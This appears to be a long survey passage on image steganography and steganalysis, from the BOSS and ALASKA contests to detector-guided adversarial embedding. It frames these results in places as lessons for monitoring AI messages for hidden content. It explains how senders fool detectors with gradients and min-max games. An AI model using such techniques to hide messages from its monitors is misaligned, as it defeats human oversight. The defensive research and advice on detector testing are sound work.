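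A participant who checked a detector on held-out training pictures would not have seen the problem, because those pictures came from the same cameras as the rest of the training set. The test pictures came from the right cameras, but only the organizers knew which of them were covers.

Some participants tried to use the test pictures anyway. Chaumont and Kouider (2012), in *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers with Boosting by Regression, and Post-Selection of Features*, trace the idea of "training on a contaminated database" to the winners' account of the contest. The database is contaminated because many of the test pictures already contain payloads. Gul and Kurugollu used a version of this idea, filtering the test pictures first. Filtering can remove some of the embedding changes, but it also removes some of the camera noise that the detector was supposed to learn. The approach also requires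 a large batch of suspect pictures from the same source, which a warden reading one letter at a time doesn't have.

That account, *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011), describes the attack in chronological order, including the dead ends and false hopes that technical papers normally leave out. Chaumont and Kouider cite it for how hard the teams worked for each percentage point. The final score of 80.3 percent therefore reflects months of trial and error against a single algorithm. A warden facing a new algorithm every week couldn't expect to do as well.

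The organizers also found that the two best teams had made largely independent errors, which suggests that combining detectors could improve accuracy. If the errors were fully independent, the top two detectors would have agreed on about 66 percent of the pictures and been right on 93 percent of those. With only yes-or-no outputs, the best way to handle the remaining third would be to use the better detector's answer, which gives the same 80.3 percent overall accuracy as using that detector alone. Improving on that would require confidence scores or a third detector. A majority vote that included a third independent detector with 67 percent accuracy would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

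### Thousands of weak clues

*Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) describes the winners' method. HUGO protected one family of statistics thoroughly, so the winners measured many others. Their detector used 33,963 numbers for each picture, about 50 times as many as SPAM.

Most of these numbers describe noise. The detector predicts each pixel from its neighbors and keeps only the prediction error, called the residual. If a pixel lies between neighbors of 100 and 104, a simple prediction is 102. If its actual value is 105, the residual is 3. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the visible scene. An embedding change of one level is tiny compared with a pixel's brightness but can be large compared with a residual. The detector then rounds the residuals, caps extreme values and counts how often each combination of residuals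 occurs among neighboring pixels.

A detector can predict a pixel from two neighbors or many, using a straight line or a curve, and each method leaves different residuals. MINMAX, one group of the winners' statistics, used residuals calculated in several directions and kept only the smallest and the largest. With residuals limited to whole numbers from −4 to 4, there are 729 possible triples for the smallest values and 729 for the largest, so the group has 1,458 numbers. HUGO did not account for such combinations when choosing which pixels to change.

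*Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) turned this into a general method. It combines many different small models of a picture's noise into a "rich model", using the training examples to help choose how to assemble them. The full version for pixels has 34,671 statistics in 106 small models, according to Binghamton University's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis*.

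When a classifier has more statistics per picture than pictures to train on, as with 33,963 statistics and 9,074 photographs, it can easily find combinations that separate the training examples by luck and fail on new pictures. Standard classifiers were also slow on data of this size. Gul and Kurugollu used only 1,237 statistics. They embedded payloads of several sizes in the same covers, measured how closely each statistic followed the payload, and discarded those that did not help. According to Chaumont and Kouider, training and classification still took more than half a day on a PC.

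The winners used an ensemble, a large group of simple classifiers that vote. Each classifier sees only a small random selection of the statistics. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights come from a standard formula, Fisher's linear discriminant, which pushes the average totals for covers and stego objects as far apart as possible relative to their spread. For $L$ classifiers with verdicts $h_l(x)$ of 0 for cover and 1 for stego, the ensemble calls picture $x$ stego if

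$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}h_l(x)>\frac{L}{2}.$$

A single member of the ensemble may be quite poor, but the members look at different evidence, so many of their errors cancel out.

Chaumont and Kouider tested such an ensemble on HUGO at the contest's payload. They used 10,000 photographs from an expanded version of the training set and left out the contest's test pictures to avoid the mismatch. They trained the ensemble on half of the photographs, each with and without a payload, and tested it on the other half. With 31 classifiers that each used 350 of 5,330 statistics, average accuracy over five runs was 75.5 percent. Using 71 classifiers raised it to 76.0 percent. Giving better classifiers more votes and removing misleading statistics brought it to 77.7 percent. The basic ensemble took less than an hour on an ordinary PC.

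Better voting thus added about two percentage points, but better statistics seem to have mattered more. Another group later reached 83.9 percent on the contest's training photographs with the same kind of ensemble and 22,153 statistics, many borrowed from research on recognizing textures. *Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* found that a single linear classifier did as well as the ensemble, as long as its training discouraged extreme weights. The ensemble's main contribution was probably speed, which let researchers try thousands of statistics and see which ones worked.

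### The designers' reply

HUGO's defeat exposed a risk in tuning an embedding method to a list of statistics. Holub and colleagues note that this tuning can make the method more detectable than before if the warden checks statistics that aren't on the list. A longer list doesn't remove the risk, because no list describes photographs completely. Designers therefore stopped protecting particular counts and began scoring each possible pixel change directly by how predictable the picture is around that pixel.

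WOW, which Holub and Fridrich published in 2012, looks at this predictability in several directions. The edge of a roof against the sky shows why direction matters. Brightness jumps across the edge, so the area may seem busy, but along the edge each pixel closely resembles the next. Rich models can detect changes in such places. WOW applies three filters that respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, and for each filter $k$ it calculates a suitability $\xi^{(k)}$, which is high where a change would be lost in the existing detail. The cost of changing the pixel is

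$$\rho=\frac{1}{\xi^{(1)}}+\frac{1}{\xi^{(2)}}+\frac{1}{\xi^{(3)}}.$$

A pixel in gravel with a suitability of 30 in all three directions has a cost of 0.1. A pixel on the roof's edge with a suitability of 30 in two directions but only 0.2 in the third has a cost of about 5, because one predictable direction is enough to make the cost high. WOW proved harder to detect than HUGO when detectors used rich models.

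S-UNIWARD, by Holub and colleagues, keeps the three filters but simplifies the calculation. It adds up the relative changes in the filters' outputs:

$$D(X,Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{u,v}\frac{|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)-W^{(k)}_{uv}(Y)|}{\sigma+|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)|}$$

Here $X$ is the cover, $Y$ is the stego object, $W^{(k)}_{uv}$ is the output of filter $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and $\sigma$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. With $\sigma=1$, a change of 0.5 in a filter's output adds 0.5 to the total where the output was zero, and about 0.01 where it was 50. The cost of a pixel is the value of $D$ when only that pixel changes. The formula also works for JPEG files, since a program can turn their coefficients back into pixels before applying the filters.

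A third version, for senders who still have the uncompressed photograph, ran into a problem. When such senders make the JPEG file, they round each coefficient, and they can hide a bit by rounding one the wrong way. Rounding 3.3 up to 4 instead of down to 3 increases the rounding error from 0.3 to 0.7. A coefficient of exactly 3.5 can go either way with the same error, so several methods gave this change a cost of zero. In high-quality files, however, exact halves turn up mostly in four of the 64 coefficients in a block, for arithmetical reasons. The costs were designed to avoid leaving a pattern, but they concentrated the changes in those four coefficients. Rich models for JPEG files keep separate statistics for each of the 64, so they could detect even small payloads. Holub and colleagues suppressed the effect by forbidding changes to exact halves in the four positions, a fix they described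 as clearly not optimal.

HILL, from 2014, changed how costs vary from one pixel to the next. It uses one filter to find detail and then two smoothing filters, the second of which averages the costs over a neighborhood. Low-cost pixels therefore form compact areas, and a single predictable-looking pixel inside a texture no longer gets a high cost.

All of these costs depend on the designer's judgment about which changes are hard to detect. *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability* introduced MiPOD, which replaces that judgment with a statistical model. MiPOD treats the noise in each pixel as a bell curve and estimates its variance $v_i$ from the surrounding pixels. The model is simple enough that we can calculate how well the best possible detector would perform. For small changes, that detector's advantage grows with the sum of $\pi_i^2/v_i^2$ over all pixels,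 where $\pi_i$ is the probability of changing pixel $i$, so doubling the variance of a pixel's noise cuts its contribution to a quarter. MiPOD chooses the probabilities that minimize this sum for a given payload. It can also estimate how much hidden data a particular photograph can safely hold. Both results depend on the bell-curve model, so a detector that uses something the model leaves out can do better than the predicted limit.

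The new methods also made it harder to estimate the length of a payload. RS analysis gave fairly steady estimates for LSB replacement at any payload length. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, found that with adaptive embedding an estimator may not respond at all to a small payload, and begins to respond only when a larger one forces changes into areas where they are easier to detect. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that the image has no hidden message or that it has a short one in areas where changes are hard to detect.

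Adaptive embedding also helps the warden work out where Alice probably made her changes. He knows the algorithm, and embedding alters the picture so little that he can estimate from the suspect file the distortion the algorithm assigns to changing each pixel. A later variant of the rich model, maxSRM, gives the likely locations more weight when it counts residuals.

None of the four methods is the hardest to detect in every kind of picture. Designers had routinely tuned and compared their methods on BOSSbase, the collection that grew out of the contest's training set. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!*, by Sedighi, Fridrich and Cogranne, compared WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD on other kinds of pictures, and the ranking changed with the source. In pictures that had once been JPEG files, WOW was the most secure of the four at every JPEG quality tested, against both the ordinary rich model and maxSRM.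 Adjusting each method's settings to the source made all four harder to detect, but still no method was best for every source. A hiding method's security therefore depends on the source of the pictures, as the unfamiliar camera had already shown for a detector's error rate.

Anyone testing a detector for AI messages could do deliberately what the BOSS organizers did by accident, and include messages from a model or type of task missing from the training data. They should report the false-alarm rate on those messages separately, because a detector with an overall accuracy of 80 percent can still flag nearly half the innocent messages from one source.

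## Neural-network detectors and embedding designed against them

People had designed the thousands of statistics in a rich model, but a neural network can learn from examples what to measure. From 2012 such networks greatly improved object recognition in photographs, and by the end of 2014 researchers had begun training them to detect hidden messages.

Most of this work used convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across a picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the numbers in the filter and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. An activation function transforms each value in the map, and the next layer applies more filters to the result. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers.

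### Keeping a signal of one brightness level

A network that recognizes cats should give the same answer however noisy the picture is, whereas a steganalyst needs the noise and doesn't need to know what the picture shows.

Pooling causes particular trouble. It shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. If embedding moves 8 percent of the pixels up or down by one level at random, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 0.28 of a level per pixel. Averaging over blocks of 64 pixels cuts that to 0.035 because the ups and downs mostly cancel, while a roof 40 levels darker than the sky stays 40 levels darker.

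Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, traces how researchers adapted the networks. In 2015, Qian and colleagues put a fixed filter from the rich models in front of their network, and many later designs used the same filter. It subtracts each pixel's value from a prediction based on its neighbors in a five-by-five square. The weights in the middle row, for example, are −1/6, 2/3, −1, 2/3 and −1/6. Each row of weights adds up to zero, so the output is zero where the image is evenly lit. If embedding raises one pixel there by one level, the output at that pixel becomes −1. *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) notes that using a single filter limits the network to one map of the noise.

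Researchers also had to change the activation functions. Qian's network used a bell-shaped function, which is high for values near zero and almost zero for large ones, so strong edges in the scene contributed little. In 2016 Xu and colleagues took absolute values after the first layer. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain using a Criterion* (2016) explains that this builds in the symmetry of the noise, which rich models also use. Xu's network reduced a 512-by-512-pixel picture to 128 numbers, while the winners of the BOSS contest had used 33,963.

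Ye and colleagues (2017) started from a whole bank of rich-model filters and let training adjust them. According to *Green Steganalyzer* (2023), they also chose an activation function to suit changes of plus or minus one:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}-T & x<-T\\ x & -T\le x\le T\\ T & x>T\end{cases}$$

With $T=3$, residuals of 1 and 2 stay distinct, while residuals of 40 and 41 both become 3. One version of the network also took as input a map of where an adaptive algorithm had probably made its changes, as maxSRM had done for rich models.

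SRNet, which Mehdi Boroumand, Mo Chen and Jessica Fridrich described in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), dropped most of these handmade parts. It learns its own noise filters, and its first seven blocks of layers do no pooling, so they keep the picture at full size. A network this deep is difficult to train because the corrections fade on their way back to the early layers, so SRNet has shortcuts that add each block's input to its output.

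Learning the filters takes more data. Chaumont estimates that SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs of covers and stego objects, while a smaller network with fixed filters can work with 4,000. More examples would improve the results further, and would probably keep helping past a million images.

### How much better the networks were

Chaumont describes the neural-network results of 2015 and 2016 as approaching those of rich models. The networks of 2017 and 2018, including Ye's and SRNet, clearly outperformed rich models. The size of the gain depends on the pictures. In *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018), Tang, Li and colleagues tested detectors on J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD, with a payload of 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient. A 20-layer network that Xu designed for JPEG files had an average error of 18.1 percent, compared with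 30.4 percent for the better of two rich models. *Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) used the same hiding method and payload rate on pictures with four times as many pixels. There the error was 6.0 percent for SRNet, 7.5 percent for Xu's network and 10.0 percent for the same rich model.

An early comparison on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel seemed to show a much larger gap between rich models and neural networks. *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) quotes errors of 24.67 percent for rich models and 7.4 percent for a small network. But the experimenters had used the same embedding key for every picture, and the network had apparently learned where the changes fell. Tang and colleagues note that such a network does much worse when each picture has its own key. Reusing the key did not help the rich models, because they count patterns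 without regard to position.

SRNet's result for the same hiding method is better supported. *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial reimplementation, reports an accuracy of 89.43 percent, compared with the published 89.77 percent. Its instructions call for a different random seed for every picture. Both accuracies correspond to an error rate of a little over 10 percent, less than half the rich models' rate, although the rich models' rate comes from a different experiment.

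The overview *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) reported that neural networks had significantly improved the detection of almost every method of hiding messages in pixels and JPEG files. The newest detectors were networks already trained to recognize objects, such as EfficientNet, and then retrained for steganalysis. They still had to avoid shrinking the image too early in the network, so Bernard and colleagues changed the first layer of their EfficientNet to keep the image at full size.

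These comparisons used hiding methods that stayed the same throughout the test. A sender who could study the detector might do much better.

### Networks that hide messages

Designers of hiding methods first tried to have neural networks do the whole task. Papers from 2017 and 2018 each described a system of three networks trained together: one to hide a message, one to read it and one to detect it. The first two learned to defeat the third. Chaumont judges both systems very easy to detect, because neither used a secret key and the detector they trained against was weak. A later system from Chaumont's own group corrected several of their faults but was still easier to detect than the hand-designed WOW. At 0.3 bits per pixel, a good network's detection error was 10.8 percent for the new system and 22.4 percent for WOW.

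AI-generated pictures also made it possible to hide a message without a cover image. In 2018 Hu and colleagues used a network that turns 100 random numbers into a small picture of a face or a plate of food. The sender derives those numbers from the payload, and the receiver uses a second network to recover them from the picture. Each picture could carry about 220 bits after error correction, or fewer than 30 characters of text.

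A detector that looks for altered pixels won't work on such a picture, because none were altered. The warden has to distinguish random numbers from numbers that encode a payload, and an encrypted payload looks random. If all the sender's innocent pictures came from the same generator, the KL divergence could in principle be zero. The warden's best clue may then be that the picture is synthetic. Chaumont warned in 2019 that detectors of synthetic images could expose the channel over time, and that nobody had yet tested its security properly. But a synthetic picture is less suspicious now that so many people generate pictures for innocent reasons.

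### Using the detector's own gradients

Tang and colleagues kept an established hiding method, J-UNIWARD, and used the detector to guide it. Training a network involves calculating gradients, which show how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the error. The same calculation, applied to the picture, shows whether raising or lowering a given coefficient would make the detector's score more like that of a cover. J-UNIWARD penalizes both directions equally. Tang and colleagues reduced the penalty on the helpful direction for only as many coefficients as needed to get the picture past the detector.

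The experiments used half a million JPEG images, half to train the detectors and half for the sender. All error rates below are averages over an even mix of cover and stego images, with 0.4 bits hidden per nonzero coefficient in the stego images.

| Detector | Ordinary J-UNIWARD | Gradient-guided embedding | Gradient-guided, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's network (the target) | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
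| GFR rich model | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR rich model | 36.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

The targeted network missed 99.6 percent of the stego objects, up from 18.7 percent. It still flagged 17.5 percent of the covers, so even with equal numbers of covers and stego objects, about 98 percent of its alarms would have been false. The rich models also did worse, although the sender had not used them. Tang and colleagues suggest that fooling a strong detector forces the sender to preserve some of the statistics that other detectors measure.

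Retraining the network on the new stego objects recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but the sender could still hide a third more data at about the same risk of detection. The retrained network detected the new method at 0.4 bits about as well as an ordinary network detected J-UNIWARD at 0.3 bits.

Retraining also assumed that the warden knew a lot about the sender's method. Tang and colleagues trained on 150,000 covers and their stego versions, with the stego versions made to evade the same detector that the sender had attacked. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) points out that a warden who knows the sender's strategy can reproduce the sender's choices and train on the results. A warden who notices only that the detector has stopped raising alarms doesn't know enough to build that training set.

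Embedding that is designed too aggressively against one detector can lose all its advantage once that detector is retrained. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues used the targeted network's gradients to guide changes to half of the coefficients in every picture, whether or not this was necessary. The network missed 96.2 percent of the stego objects. After retraining, its error was 18.7 percent, the same as for ordinary J-UNIWARD.

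The two sides then took turns for five rounds. After each of the sender's turns, the current detector missed 97.6 to 99.6 percent of the stego objects. Each retraining reduced the average error to between 23 and 26 percent. Neither side made lasting progress, and the paper concludes that whoever moves last has a great advantage.

Whether the sender or the investigator adapts last depends on how the monitoring works. Chaumont observes, in discussing mismatched training data, that a sender facing a detector in live operation can change strategy while the detector stays the same. An investigator with stored pictures, however, can develop a new detector after the sender has finished.

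### Does the exchange settle down?

The sender doesn't have to wait for a real opponent's next move. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2021), in *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, had the sender simulate both sides and keep every detector from earlier rounds. For each cover, the sender makes several stego versions $z$ and chooses the one that does best against its most dangerous detector:

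$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\max_{f\in\{f_0,\dots,f_k\}} f(z)$$

Here $f(z)$ is a detector's score, which is higher when the picture looks more like a stego object. Suppose one version of the picture scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two detectors and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. The sender chooses the second because its highest score, 0.6, is lower than the other's 0.9. A new detector is then trained on the chosen pictures and added to the set, and the next round begins.

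According to the paper, the procedure converges if the simulated detectors are varied enough and the sender can evade any single one. Over eight rounds, the error rate of Xu's network on JPEG images of quality 75 rose from 7.1 to 20.7 percent. At quality 95, it reached 49.2 percent after three rounds, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

*Backpack* found a weakness in this first version. The gradient method could attack only one detector at a time, so pictures that fooled the newest detector were often obvious to older ones. The new method attacked the whole set together. After seven rounds against successive versions of Xu's network, the errors were much higher:

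| Detector | Ordinary J-UNIWARD | Earlier gradient method | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's network | 7.5% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
| SRNet | 6.0% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DCTR rich model | 16.2% | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| GFR rich model | 10.0% | 25.8% | 31.5% |

Xu's network had become almost useless, even after training on the new pictures. SRNet, which the sender had not included in the simulation, still classified more than 84 percent of the pictures correctly. So the exchange between sender and detector can stabilize within the simulation, but only for the kinds of detector the sender included, and a detector of a different design can start it again.

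Including more designs takes a lot of computation. When Bernard and colleagues added SRNet and EfficientNet to the sender's set, each picture took about 16 minutes on a powerful graphics processor by the third round. From the fourth round, the networks no longer all fit in the processor's memory, so the sender attacked only those from the last three rounds. A sender with more computing power could include more networks.

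The payload's size also affects how easily embedding can evade a detector. In *Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack*, Butora and Fridrich had found an unusually strong clue in JPEG files of quality 99 and 100. The original pixels were whole numbers, and these files store them so precisely that decompression gives values closer to whole numbers than chance would explain. Embedding pushes the values away from whole numbers. At quality 100 and 0.1 bits per nonzero coefficient, a network that used these rounding errors missed 3 of 5,000 stego objects and wrongly flagged none of 5,000 covers. Bernard and colleagues found this detector too hard to evade, so they cut the payload to a tenth. Four rounds of the simulation then raised the detector's error from 6 to 36 percent.

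This is the best detector result in the whole exchange, and it came from knowing how JPEG files work. But a test on 5,000 covers is too small to show that most of the detector's alarms would be correct in a search like the one on eBay.

Anyone monitoring AI messages should measure a detector's errors again after a sender has trained against it, and keep a second detector of a different design that the sender cannot access. Storing the messages would also let the monitor check them again with a later detector, when the sender can no longer change them.

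## The ALASKA contests and images from unknown sources

SRNet and its rivals reached their low error rates in conditions that a working investigator never gets. In 2013 eight researchers, including Jessica Fridrich, Andrew Ker and Patrick Bas, made this complaint about the whole field in *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*. They argued that most published results, including their own, applied only in the laboratory. A typical experiment took one tidy collection of photographs, hid payloads of a known size with a known method, and tested the detector on more pictures from the same collection. The organizers of a new contest, ALASKA, reviewed papers from 2016 to 2019 and found that researchers were still testing this way.

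In *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*, Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas (2019) explain that they wanted a contest with the constraints of a forensic investigation, so they used several hiding methods, images from many sources, and a score that penalized false alarms.

### The first contest

ALASKA ran from September 2018 to March 2019. The organizers released 50,000 raw photographs, the unprocessed data from camera sensors, along with the programs they had used to turn raw files into covers. Those programs resized, sharpened or denoised each picture at random and saved it as a color JPEG file. Yousfi lists the other variations in *Modern Steganalysis*: the pictures measured between 512 and 1,024 pixels on a side, the JPEG quality ranged from 60 to 100, the payload depended on the picture's size, and the contest used four hiding methods, including J-UNIWARD and a descendant of F5 called nsF5.

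Competitors had to order 5,000 test pictures from most to least suspicious. The organizers could draw the whole ROC curve from that order, and they ranked the teams by missed detections at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Andreas Westfeld, the author of F5, got the first perfect score while other teams were still downloading the data. He had found errors in how the website handled odd submissions, and had also noticed that the stego files had different timestamps from the covers. A neural network given those timestamps would have learned to use them too, and its error rate would have been misleadingly low.

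Of 285 registered users, 41 took an active part. The organizers had published an "upper bound", their estimate of how well anyone was likely to do, and a competitor passed it in October by missing about 64 percent of the stego objects. In November a team from Binghamton University entered with 44 percent. These are the final results from ALASKA (2019):

| Team | Missed at 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching half |
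|---|---|---|
| Binghamton University | 25.2% | 0.71% |
| Shenzhen University | 51.6% | 5.86% |
| Third place | 53.8% | 7.67% |

Binghamton missed about half as many stego objects as Shenzhen in the first column, and its false-alarm rate in the second was about one-eighth of Shenzhen's. Yousfi, a member of the winning team, noticed that only about 10 percent of the test pictures carried a payload. At that proportion, nearly nine out of ten alarms were correct when the false-alarm rate was set to 0.71 percent. In a search of two million pictures containing 20 stego objects, the same setting would find ten of the 20 and wrongly flag about 14,200 other pictures.

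The winning detector was a collection of detectors. *Breaking ALASKA* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained separate SRNets for each JPEG quality from 60 to 98. One SRNet took three or four days to train, so training even one network from scratch for each of those 39 qualities would have taken one machine about four months. The networks could only handle tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. For larger pictures, a second, smaller network combined the average, variance, minimum and maximum of 512 measurements.

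The team also had to detect four hiding methods at once. Four detectors, each trained on one method, gave unpredictable results on pictures made with another. A single network with five output classes (cover, or one of the four methods) worked best. Its suspicion score was the sum of the probabilities it gave to the four methods. Yousfi also lists as a lesson that SRNet was not universal and had failed to detect nsF5.

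### What rounding gives away

The team used rounding errors to detect hidden messages in JPEG files of quality 99 and 100. It discovered this clue while working on the contest, and Bernard and colleagues later found it hard to evade. The discovery was unexpected because such files have more nonzero coefficients and so more room for a payload.

Butora and Fridrich worked out how the clue arises. At quality 100, a JPEG program rounds each of a block's 64 coefficients to the nearest whole number. The rounding error is usually spread evenly between −½ and ½, with a variance of 1/12. When a viewer program turns the coefficients back into pixels, the error in each pixel is a weighted sum of the 64 errors in its block. The squares of the weights add up to one, so the pixel error also has a variance of 1/12, or a standard deviation of about 0.29 of a brightness level. It follows a bell curve because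 it is a sum of many small errors. The original pixel was a whole number, so the decompressed value tends to be close to a whole number too.

The investigator doesn't know the original pixel and can only measure the distance $x$ to the nearest whole number. An error of 0.6 therefore looks like an error of −0.4 from the next number up, and the bell curve folds back on itself:

$$\nu(x;s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\sum_{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x+n)^2}{2s}\right),\qquad -\tfrac12\le x<\tfrac12$$

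The sum runs over all whole numbers $n$, and $s$ is the variance before folding. For a cover, $s$ is 1/12, and distances near zero are more than twice as common as distances near one half. Embedding moves some coefficients up or down by one, and those changes spread over the pixels just as the rounding errors do. If embedding changes one coefficient in 15, $s$ rises from 0.083 to 0.15, and distances near zero become only about 1.2 times as common as those near one half. A 512 by 512 pixel image gives 262,144 measurements, so it is easy to see that the distribution has flattened this much.

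This argument holds wherever the embedding puts its changes. Placing them in textured areas protects an adaptive method against rich models but does not help here, because the rounding errors contain almost nothing of the scene. Butora and Fridrich trained one SRNet on ordinary decompressed images and another on the rounding errors alone, both to detect J-UNIWARD. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

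| Payload (bits per nonzero coefficient) | Quality 100, pictures | Quality 100, rounding errors | Quality 99, pictures | Quality 99, rounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88.3% | 99.98% | 85.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.5% | 99.98% | 72.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 56.8% | 99.5% | 54.4% | 79.9% |

The network design is the same in every column. Only the input changed, and someone who understood the file format had chosen it. A network trained on rounding errors from one hiding method was also rather good at detecting methods that were not in its training data, which the contest's other detectors did not do reliably.

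The clue fades quickly below quality 99, because the program divides the coefficients by larger numbers before rounding and the errors grow. At quality 98 the smallest variance for any pixel is 0.24, found only at the four corner pixels of each block, and even there the folded curve is flat to within 2 percent. Still, quality 100 accounts for 14 percent of the JPEG files with standard settings that people upload to the photo site Flickr, and quality 99 for another 4 percent. *Extending the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack to Double Compressed Images* (Butora and Fridrich, 2021) extends the method to some pictures saved twice, as long as the first quality was at least 93 and the second was no lower than the first.

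If the contest had the same mix of qualities as Flickr, and Binghamton's team caught every stego object at 99 and 100, it must have missed about 31 percent of the rest at 5 percent false alarms. Shenzhen missed 51.6 percent overall, so most of Binghamton's lead at that false-alarm rate came from something other than the rounding discovery. The discovery probably helped more with the 0.71 percent figure. Because it let the team catch 18 percent of the stego objects with almost no false alarms, the team needed only 39 percent of the others to reach half.

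### Outsiders and a second contest

The organizers held ALASKA 2 in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *ALASKA 2 Steganalysis Challenge* (2020) explains that they held another contest because real-world use of the best existing detectors was "hardly possible".

The training set this time had 75,000 covers, each in four versions, one clean and three with payloads hidden by different methods. The test set had 5,000 images. Kaggle attracted many more participants, most with no background in steganography, and 1,115 teams made 21,203 submissions.

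The score was a weighted area under the ROC curve. The part of the area below a detection rate of 40 percent counted double:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2A_{\text{low}}+A_{\text{high}}}{1.4}$$

Here $A_{\text{low}}$ is the area below the 40 percent line and $A_{\text{high}}$ the area above it. A perfect detector has areas of 0.4 and 0.6 and scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.59.

The organizers had wanted a measure at a low false-alarm rate, and the weighted area was a compromise. A measure at a single low rate depends on very few pictures. If half of the 5,000 had been covers, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would have meant only two or three covers wrongly flagged, and a submission could have risen in the rankings by getting those few right by luck. The weighted area is much more stable, but it gives little credit for detection at the very low false-alarm rates an investigator needs.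 A detector that caught nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 1 percent, and everything after that, would score 0.99.

The leading teams mostly retrained object-recognition networks, especially Google's EfficientNet, instead of using SRNet. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs of things like dogs and cars. Fridrich's group later compared the designs and found that the retrained networks did clearly better than SRNet and needed less training.

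This result seems odd, because a network that recognizes dogs has learned to ignore noise. The likely explanation is that SRNet starts from random numbers and has to find a very faint signal before it can improve. A network trained on ImageNet starts with filters that already respond to edges and textures, which help predict what a clean picture would look like at each point. Retraining then only has to make the network use the difference between that prediction and the actual image.

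The pictures in ALASKA 2 were more uniform than those in a real investigation would be, and the same organizers supplied both the training and test pictures. Neither contest could measure how well detectors work on pictures from a source that nobody thought to include.

### Where a mismatch comes from

Cover-source mismatch had already affected the BOSS competitors, whose detectors performed worse on images from one unfamiliar camera. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, reviewed more than 100 papers on the problem and found that serious study of its causes began only in 2018. In one of their examples, a change of camera raised a detector's error rate from 15 percent to that of random guessing.

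Some pictures are harder to classify than others, and this difficulty must be separated from the effect of mismatch. Suppose a detector trained on one phone's photographs makes errors on 30 percent of a second phone's. If a detector trained on the second phone's photographs would still make errors on 20 percent, researchers call that 20 percent the source's intrinsic difficulty. The other 10 percentage points are the "regret", the extra error from training on the wrong pictures.

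A simple calculation shows why detectors can lose so much accuracy on images from unknown sources. In raw sensor data, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. If that noise has a variance of 1, a mild blur that gives each pixel half its own value and a quarter of each neighbor's in the same row cuts the variance to 0.375 and leaves neighboring pixels with a correlation of 0.67. A sharpening filter with weights of −0.25, 1.5 and −0.25 raises the variance to 2.375 and makes the correlation −0.32. Embedding that moves 8 percent of the pixels by one level adds only 0.08 to the variance. The two ordinary edits therefore differ in variance by 2, which is 25 times the change caused by embedding.

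Mallet and colleagues describe the general pattern in the same way. Embedding shifts images from any source a short distance in roughly the same direction, but the sources themselves lie much farther apart. A detection threshold that separates one source's covers from its stego objects may therefore put all of another source's images on one side. The detector then either raises many false alarms, because the covers fall on the stego side, or misses hidden messages, because the stego objects fall on the cover side. The misses are harder for an investigator to notice.

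In principle, any step between the lens and the file can cause this. The sensor matters, as does its ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies light and noise together. Later steps include developing the raw file in software, resizing, sharpening, denoising and finally JPEG compression. In 2020 Giboulot, Cogranne, Borghys and Bas examined the steps separately in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*. Most sensors record a single color at each pixel, and software fills in the other two. The choice of method for filling them in was not a main cause, but a small error about the JPEG quality could make detection substantially worse.

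The choice of development software can matter even when the software performs only the most basic steps. Mallet and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three programs used this way on the same kind of raw data. Two of the coefficients in the resulting files tended to rise together with one program and to move in opposite directions with another.

Better networks haven't eliminated the problem. In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022) varied the sensor, ISO setting, processing and content of the pictures, and found that neural networks were still very sensitive to mismatch.

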